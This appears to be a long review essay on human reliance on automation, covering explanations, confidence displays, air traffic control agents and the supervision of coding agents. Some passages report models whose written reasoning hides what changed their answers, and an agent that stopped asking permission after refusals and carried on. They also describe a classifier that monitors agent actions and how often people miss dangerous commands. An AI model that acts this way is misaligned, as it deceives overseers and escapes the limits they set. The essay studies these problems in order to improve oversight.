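|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because someone who repeatedly sees errors follow a certain kind of explanation can learn to distrust that kind of explanation. In three studies with data on individual decisions, people learned over time to side with an AI that performed better than they did, but only when they had informative signals.

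The evidence for combining explanations with feedback is thin. The positive estimate comes from 24 results, its interval includes zero, and no study in the set varied whether people received feedback. Comparisons between studies can also mislead, as Bansal's experiment shows. Participants who had explanations and feedback outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but those who had feedback and saw only the AI's confidence did just as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations.

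Many operators would have trouble getting such feedback. A controller who overrides a proposed route sees how their own route turns out, but not how the proposed one would have.

Explaining where the automation is weak may be more useful than justifying each decision. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task. They expect such guidance to help most when people and AI are good at different cases. But knowing a weakness can help an operator decide only if they can tell whether it applies to the case at hand. An operator told that "the system struggles with pumps under repair" can check for that, while a general reason for occasional failures mostly makes them seem excusable. This may be why an explanation of possible errors increased misuse in Dzindolet's third study.

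### Raising reliance when people trust too little

If operators are rejecting good advice, even a general increase in reliance can help. The used-car buyers overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one. Explanations reduced this loss. The explanation in Dzindolet's study likewise reduced disuse of detectors that deserved more trust.

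Increasing operators' reliance on automation is worthwhile if they should follow the automation when they disagree with it. The designer can judge this beforehand by comparing the automation's record and the harm its errors do with those of the operators. If the comparison favours the automation, an explanation that persuades operators to follow it will improve results even if it teaches them nothing.

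*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing people arguments for the AI's recommendation only when their trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce under-reliance more than it increases over-reliance, and that people who are already sceptical will examine the arguments more critically. The approach would at least avoid persuading people who already trust the AI too much. But low trust in a recommendation may be justified, and an argument shown then could lead an operator to abandon a correct override. Daeunert's operator, who feels that something is off, is the kind of person who would be shown one.

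Persuading operators to trust automation also leaves them unprepared if the automation changes. In Dzindolet's study, the explanation raised students' trust even in inferior detectors, so an explanation that corrects under-trust in a good system could sustain over-trust if the system deteriorates. The designer would have to monitor the system's accuracy and withdraw the explanation once the extra trust was no longer warranted, because the explanation would not help operators notice the decline.

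Some work, such as medicine, requires a human to take part for moral or legal reasons. Bansal and colleagues also argue that if explanations only reassure doctors and make them more compliant, the doctors' agreement adds little protection against the AI's errors. If the designer only wants operators to follow the automation more often, it may be more honest to let the automation decide and save the operators' attention for cases where they have their own evidence.

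## Helping the operator judge a single decision

Information about a decision helps the operator if it makes a wrong decision look different from a right one and doesn't take too much time or effort to use. Many of the explanations in the experiments on apartments, reviews and X-rays looked much the same whether the AI was right or wrong, so they mainly changed how often people followed the AI. Other information would expose every error but takes too long to use, such as a full record of a route planner's calculations when a controller has 30 seconds to answer a pilot.

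### Automation that operators can follow

One remedy, which Bainbridge proposed, is to make the automation decide by methods and at a rate that operators can follow, although this reduces its performance somewhat.

Whether a method that operators can follow is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many of its errors they can correct. Suppose the best method is right in 95 of 100 decisions and the simpler method that operators can follow is right in 92. If operators could correct none of the best method's five errors, the simpler method would be better only if they corrected more than three of its eight. Each right decision they wrongly overrode would cancel out one correction. If a decision has to take effect within seconds, there is no time for a method slow enough for operators to follow.

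Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Engineers of her time saw it as a human strength that people under strain get gradually worse instead of stopping altogether. She thought computers should not copy this, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver shows the danger, since it kept supplying plausible positions after it lost its signal.

Displays can help by showing the correct range for each reading. But Bainbridge pointed out that a computer able to work out the correct values could also check the readings itself.

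### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Designers can also leave the automation as it is and make its results easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone (83.5% in a pilot). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a line from the start of the maze to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

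In mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, the line showing the route made no measurable difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. Written directions, which listed each step as left, right, up or down, were no better than the suggestion alone. They described the same route as the line but took more effort to follow.

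The cost of checking can explain this pattern. Suppose that solving a maze takes time s, checking the line takes time c, and the AI is right in a share a of cases. Someone who checks every suggestion, and solves the maze only when the check fails, spends on average

c + (1 − a) × s

Checking a suggestion saves time on average only if the time it takes to check (c) is less than the share of suggestions that are right (a) multiplied by the time it takes to solve the maze unaided (s). In a small maze, following the suggested line takes nearly as long as finding the way out, so the line saves little or nothing, but in a large maze it saves most of the work. If nobody made a mistake in checking, accuracy could also rise to about 97%, because people would accept the 80% of suggestions that were right and solve 83.5% of the remaining mazes themselves.

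Accepting every suggestion unchecked is quicker still, so people also need a reason to check. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so over-reliance can be avoided.

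The conditions were close to ideal, though, because the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which is seldom true of real systems. In the most successful version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But a computer that can mark an illegal step can also reject the answer, so it would not need a person to catch that kind of error.

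### A drawn route and a list of weights

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves individual decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI picks an exit from a maze and draws a route to it, a person can confirm the exit is right by checking that the route crosses no walls, however the AI found it.

A list of feature weights seldom helps an operator judge a single decision. It might show a loan officer that an applicant's low income counted heavily against them and their long employment counted slightly in their favour. Both could be true whether or not the applicant would repay the loan.

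Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, whose solutions can be very slow to find but are quick to check. The format of an explanation matters less than whether it lets the operator verify the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review are not enough to show whether the reviewer liked the film, because the verdict may be in a sentence that the AI did not highlight.

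To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but the gain also appeared when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. All five successes also involved mazes or questions with a definite answer, so the task may matter more than the explanation. Fok and Weld largely accept this, and believe that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. For example, nobody can verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

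Even a good explanation may let the operator confirm a right answer but not rule out a wrong one. In a maze task, if the AI's route goes through a wall, that route is illegal, but there may be a legal route to the same exit. The operator then has to solve the maze from scratch or risk rejecting a right answer because the AI gave a wrong reason for it.

What helps the operator also depends on the question. If people have to find the nearest of three exits, a route to one of them does not show whether another is closer. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. Layton and colleagues similarly suggested that the computer should offer pilots the best route of each kind.

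Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, an explanation need not describe how the AI reached its answer. Bainbridge, by contrast, wanted operators to follow the computer's own steps. The two arguments suit different situations. An operator who can inspect the result has little need to know the method. If a decision's effects will take hours to appear, the operator may have only the method to examine, and a false account of it would mislead them.

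### Controllers watching two software agents

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that could propose instructions for aircraft. For *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents manage simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and does not plan beyond its next instruction. The other, Falcon, searches for the best combination of plans for a flight and all the aircraft that affect it.

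For a selected flight, the display marked the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with that flight. It also listed recent instructions and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes. The researchers chose this information after discussions with controllers, because controllers consider it in their own work.

The display helped controllers diagnose some faults. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers noticed that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which closes a gap by one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. But in another case, Hawk kept giving headings to a flight that they thought should have gone back to its own navigation, and they could not understand why.

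Controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon. They valued Falcon's complete plans, but one said the display was "a lot to interpret". These reactions fit Bainbridge's view that operators need methods they can follow. Procter and colleagues do not compare how well the two agents managed the traffic, so it is unknown whether Hawk's simplicity makes it less effective.

Understanding an agent did not always lead controllers to trust it. One controller said they became increasingly negative about an agent as it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust a transparent and safe agent if its work falls short of their professional standards. They add that trust depends on how people develop and test a tool and train its users.

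Such distrust can be justified, because an agent that acts late leaves less time to correct a mistake. But if an agent's instructions are unusual but safe and efficient, overriding them is disuse. The sessions cannot show which case was more common. The controllers only watched, and the researchers did not measure whether the display would have helped controllers accept good instructions and reject bad ones.

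*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes another use for decisions that controllers can understand. An agent called Mallard shows how it has classified a conflict between aircraft, which strategy it has chosen from a library, and which manoeuvres it plans. Controllers could object to a particular step, and developers could use the objections to add strategies or rank the existing ones differently. A disagreement would help improve later decisions even if nobody could settle it at the time.

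### Advice that matches the controller's own methods

Controllers may find advice easier to judge if it resembles what they would have done themselves. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) called this match strategic conformance and tested it with 16 professional controllers. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes the experiment in detail.

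The controllers first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. About three weeks later, they received advice on the same conflicts and believed it came from automation. Half of the advice repeated their own earlier solutions, in traffic scenes that the researchers had rotated to make them hard to recognise. The other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict in a different but workable way.

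Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9.

Both kinds of advice were safe, so the result does not show that matching helps controllers catch bad advice. Controllers may have checked a familiar solution more quickly or examined it less carefully. Westin warns that personalised systems can affect acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. Automation that learned a controller's bad habits along with the good ones would share more of the controller's errors.

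Controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions when shown replays of them. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, had 14 controllers and trainees each solve the same conflict four times. All of them followed some broad pattern at least three times, such as moving the same aircraft, but only three people turned the same aircraft to the right all four times. A replay could therefore match a controller's general strategy and still differ from what they would do on the day they saw it.

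*Automation transparency and personalized decision support* reports that nine trainees accepted matching advice slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022), gave mixed results. It tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The advice reflected the controller's own preferences, the group's preferences, or a computer's optimised solution. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice in one Italian scenario, but preferred the personal advice in one Swedish scenario. The researchers had only six solutions per controller for each conflict, too few to train a reliable personal model, so they derived the personal advice from patterns in those solutions.

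The same study varied how much information came with the advice. The simplest display showed only the new heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The extra information did not make controllers more likely to accept the advice overall, and sometimes seemed to make them less likely to accept it. Controllers who preferred a distance close to the advised one generally responded more favourably. Westin and colleagues suggest that the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to compare the advice with their own preference. This improves their ability to judge the advice, even if they reject it more often, but a solution that differs from a controller's preference is not necessarily worse.

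### Showing the automation's confidence

A system can also show how likely it is to be right in each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers gave their own answer, then chose between it and a statistical model's answer. Half of them had to choose without seeing the model's answer. The model was right in 75% of cases and the workers in 65%. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

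Without this message, people chose the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With it, they chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%. The message made their trust better calibrated from case to case, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain that cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and that the model did better than people at every level of confidence. Suppose that, in doubtful cases, the model is right 60% of the time and the person 55%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right in 55% of those cases, so a low confidence score gives the person no reason to prefer their own answer. When the model was confident, people seldom disagreed with it anyway. A low score is more useful to an operator who has information that the model lacks or who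 can inspect the pump.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an explanation by showing nine people bars for how much each attribute had contributed to the model's answer. They chose the model's answer about equally often at all levels of confidence, as did people given no extra information, though nine people are too few to rule out a small effect.

An operator can read a confidence score quickly, but the score has to be accurate. In this experiment it closely matched how often the model was right, but not every system's score does. Cancro and colleagues add that researchers use "confidence" to mean different things, such as how often a system has been right in similar cases or how closely the current case resembles its training data. A system may report high confidence in a case unlike any it has learned from, so an operator may need to see both figures.

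### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators who form their own view first may be less likely to accept whatever the automation suggests. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but in a quarter of cases it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

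The researchers tried three designs meant to make people think. Participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table combines these three designs and compares them with a design that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. The figures for cases where the AI was right are estimated from the other two rows.

| Share of ingredients correctly identified | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
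|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, the designs that made people think reduced the share who followed it from 64% to 48%. But people also seem to have made less use of its correct suggestions. In every 100 cases, they gained about five correct answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right. This is worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one. Even so, when the AI was wrong, people did much worse with these designs than without any AI.

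The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that answering first works better than a delay. Guo and colleagues' analysis of predictions about defendants also suggests a limit to answering first, which improved how often people followed the AI but not their choice of when to follow it.

Participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also tended to do better on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system less. An operator who answers first also has to work out every case, including the many in which the automation is right.

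Asking operators for their own answer first may help more if they have something to base it on. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two experiments, each with 90 online participants who decided whether to land a probe on Mars. All of them judged the proposed landing before seeing the AI's recommendation, but only some were first shown information about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. The AI's recommendations were always right in one experiment and right 60% of the time in the other, where they failed under a particular condition.

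People who had the background information made better decisions, both before and after the recommendation, and were better at recognising when the AI would fail. However, they also learned whether the AI rated the conditions as safe, and this rating was always correct, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra advice. They had to study three more screens, and some had to answer questions about them. The experiments had no time limit, but few control rooms could give operators unlimited time to decide.

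### Letting operators adjust the advice

An operator who dislikes part of a recommendation might accept the rest if they can change that part. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output slightly. The controllers in Westin's 2022 study could similarly change an advised heading by a few degrees before accepting it.

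In one Swedish scenario, the optimised advice would have kept two aircraft about 10.5 nautical miles apart, more than twice the usual minimum of 5. With the fullest display, controllers whose own preferences were furthest from the advice reduced this distance by a median of 3.2 miles, and the others by 1.1 miles. Either change would still leave more than 7 miles, so controllers could move closer to their preferred distance while keeping the rest of the solution. Because all the controllers could make such changes, we cannot tell from the experiment whether this option made them more willing to use the advice.

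Adjusting advice takes time and can make good advice worse. Designers can limit that harm by allowing only small changes, but this also limits the benefit. A nurse who can change a recommended dose by at most 5% cannot fix one that is ten times too high. Operators still need to be able to reject advice completely when it is badly wrong.

### Practising with failures

Training that includes examples of wrong decisions can teach operators to recognize them. Among Skitka's crews, those who learned about specific kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions than those who were only told to verify. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave all their participants practice with failures. In the first experiment, the AI was wrong in two of ten practice mazes for participants with small and medium mazes, and participants learned immediately whether their answers were right. This practice may have helped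 them use the drawn routes, but nobody ran the experiment without it, so its effect is unknown.

Bainbridge warns against giving operators this experience by making the computer fail more often at work, because they would then stop trusting it. Suppose the computer makes one error in 1,000 decisions and managers add nine artificial errors to keep operators alert. The operators would see one error in every 100 decisions, and they could reasonably start to override more of the computer's correct decisions.

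Simulators let operators practise handling failures without adding those failures to the automation's real record. They can present rare faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. The cost of a simulator depends on the type of fault it teaches. Simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach faults that show in steady readings, but operators need a moving simulation to learn faults that appear as changes over time.

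No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, and engineers may not know how a plant would behave during a fault they have predicted but never seen. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general strategies for solving problems with the information they have. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, and she finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

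## When the automation is a language model or an AI agent

Practising with failures works best when a system fails in recognisable ways. A plant controller with a faulty sensor tends to go wrong in the same way each time. But a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can answer a hard question correctly and then get an easier one wrong. It also explains its own answers, and its explanations can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

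AI agents change the operator's choice because they may spend an hour reading files, running commands and editing documents. The operator has to decide whether to approve a step, interrupt the work or take over. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. An operator who checks every step will find nothing wrong in about 99 of 100 checks, but one who checks only the result may find that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it.

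### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. In one part of each match, a team agreed on its own answer, saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave a final answer. The questions were meant to be hard for both people and AI, but in different ways.

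The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. The final score was higher than the 77.6% possible by always picking the better of the two agents with perfect hindsight, whereas people in many earlier experiments did worse than the AI alone. These players knew their subject and seem to have known when they were stuck. When they had no answer or were unsure of it, they adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind today's best, so the players may have had more to contribute than they would now.

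Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.9% and an over-reliance rate of 1.7%, but the rates have different denominators. The under-reliance rate is the share of 998 cases in which a team was wrong at first and failed to adopt a right answer from an agent. The over-reliance rate is the share of 666 cases in which a team was right at first and switched to a wrong answer. That makes about 39 cases of under-reliance and 11 of over-reliance. These counts are approximate because the two denominators add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions, although no decision can belong to both groups.

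Both rates depended heavily on whether an agent agreed with the team's first answer:

| Team's first answer | Did an agent agree with it? | Cases | Error rate | Errors (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | No | 967 | 2.0% | 19 |
| Wrong | Yes | 31 | 64.5% | 20 |
| Right | Yes | 604 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Right | No | 62 | 12.9% | 8 |

About half of the missed answers came from 31 cases in which one agent repeated the team's mistake. Teams with a right answer seldom gave it up if an agent supported it, and an agent nearly always did. The 1.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about someone who consults a single AI system, because that person has no support for a right answer when the system is wrong.

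Agreement between the two agents also helped teams choose. Teams missed a right answer in 0.7% of cases when the agents agreed and in 6.2% when they disagreed. In Gor and colleagues' analysis, teams that switched to an answer both agents gave were right every time, but the analysis excluded cases in which the team and both agents were wrong. As with the two verdicts shown to the used-car buyers, agreement may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the quiz agents shared underlying models.

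Gor and colleagues then tested how well each of 57 features of the agents' explanations predicted whether the answer was right and whether people chose it. A rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness 76% of the time, and a rating of its reasoning's coherence did so 72% of the time, compared with about 59% for guessing that every answer was right. The best predictors of people's choices were superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%) and how closely its wording resembled the question's (66%). Only one feature, citing specific clues from the question as evidence, was among the best predictors of both.

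Another language model, GPT-4o, rated understanding and coherence. It may have been able to answer some of the questions itself and rated right answers more highly, so a person reading the same explanations might find these features less informative. Still, the players improved with practice. When the agents disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

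### Warmth and the decision to verify

A chatbot's tone is another superficial feature that can affect whether people accept its answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time. Some used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web or ask other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

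Whether people checked seemed to depend mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to check, while the chatbot's warmth made no measurable difference.

Warmth did roughly double the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large (p = 0.057). The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not statistically significant when the two kinds of answer were combined.

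Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and many websites credit them instead, so checking a website can easily confirm the chatbot's mistake. People who consulted other AI systems more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. People who consult several systems may therefore be more accurate for other reasons.

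### Whether stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the system to its answer. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is generated text and can leave out something that determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model got there.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early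 2025, and newer ones may differ.

At such rates, an operator who finds no bad reason in a model's stated reasoning should be only slightly reassured. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers depend on something improper, and that the stated reasoning reveals this in a quarter of those cases. An operator who reads the reasoning behind an answer and finds nothing improper should lower their estimate of the chance that the answer depends on something improper only from 10% to about 8%.

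An operator can still learn from an unfaithful explanation if it contains claims they can check. In the maze experiments, a person could check a drawn route without knowing how the AI had found it. If a coding agent reports that it deleted a function because no other file used it, the operator can search the other files for the function. If the search finds nothing, the deletion was probably safe, even if something else led the agent to delete it.

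Faithfulness matters more when the operator has to predict what the agent will do next, such as when deciding whether to leave it running for an hour. If the agent really deletes whatever makes a test fail, its next deletion may be harmful, and the operator can't foresee that from a true statement about the first one.

An agent's reasoning can also be too long for people to review. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those asked in the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of information, and 62.6% said they had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

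### Approving, interrupting and taking over

In the other part of each quiz match, agents could answer without consulting their team, so the team had to decide in advance whether to let them. The team could lose points for a wrong answer, and it could only leave an agent active or mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active throughout. Yet 73% of the muting decisions came later than would have been best with perfect foresight. Some delay is unavoidable, since a team has no reason to mute an agent until it has seen the agent make mistakes.

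Most of the recent data on supervising agents comes from programming. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command. Many interventions therefore concern what the operator wants, which the operator knows better than the agent does.

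Refusing one of an agent's steps is a weaker override than switching a plant to manual control, because the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. He could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. An operator who objects to the goal has to stop the agent or rule out the whole approach.

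Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was originally set to request approval for every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task.

Supervision also changes with experience. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises an earlier Anthropic analysis, use of fully automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

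Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts the analysis, notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may have changed a setting they never liked. People who approve each step also have less to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it runs. And interrupting more often does not show that users interrupt at the right moments.

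### Whether frequent approval shows over-trust

A 97% approval rate does not prove over-trust, just as a high override rate does not prove disuse. As with the drug warnings, researchers have to look specifically at how people respond to the dangerous cases.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

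Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, which matters when blocking a harmless command delays the work.

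A second check by these testers would have added little. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%. They caught an even smaller share of these than of dangerous commands in general.

Evidence from ordinary work is less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who were only becoming better calibrated would have kept inspecting the code just as closely.

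But comments are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, because better code gives them less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved during the period and that they had no direct measure of its quality. Their results could reflect either growing over-trust or reviewers learning that the code had become more reliable.

The surveys give more reason for concern. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Some interviewees blamed deadlines or the number of requests, so approval may reflect fatigue as well as trust. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.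 The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

An agent might read a file of passwords or send data to an outside service without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing that code is not enough. Whether to approve each step or check the result should depend on whether the operator can see and undo the effects. If an agent edits a file that has a backup, wrongly following it does little harm, so it is sensible to let it continue and inspect the result. If it is about to delete a customer database, the operator should check first.

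Approving every step wastes effort on the harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, they have to read about 7,400 requests to stop one dangerous command. At five seconds each, that takes about ten hours. Moving from approval to monitoring can therefore be sensible, provided operators save their attention for steps they cannot reverse.

It is uncertain whether people check an agent's riskier actions more carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. But Wu and colleagues found that, for six of seven kinds of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards to compensate. Differences between developers accounted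 for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%. Personal habit seems to matter more than it should, as with the people who checked every chatbot answer or none.

Setting rules in advance does not necessarily solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on automated review. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for approval, and people then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

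Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans. Users of this mode no longer judge most steps, but they have to decide how far to trust both the classifier and the agent. Anthropic still recommends manual review when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Uncertainty, questions and evidence

A language model's answers can include expressions of doubt, which help the operator only if they appear more often in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested such wording in a 2024 medical question-answering experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite. When answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. But according to Yazan and colleagues, people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

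Numerical confidence scores have the same limitation. When the quiz teams chose an answer mainly because of an agent's confidence score, they were right only about half the time. The agents arrived at their scores in different ways, so 93% from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. An agent's answer was more likely to be right when the confidence of its wording matched its score. An operator who reads "this is clearly the cause" beside a confidence score of 55% therefore has some reason to check the answer.

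An agent can also ask before it acts. According to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. These questions are most useful when operators can answer them from their own knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. Operators may think more carefully about a question on what they meant than about a request to run an unfamiliar command. This could be one reason people reject plans so much more often than permission requests, though the two rates are not directly comparable because a rejected plan may only need a small revision.

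Operators can better tell right work from wrong when they have evidence they can inspect. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes developers who increasingly rely on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a fault. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect the code and to review risky actions closely.

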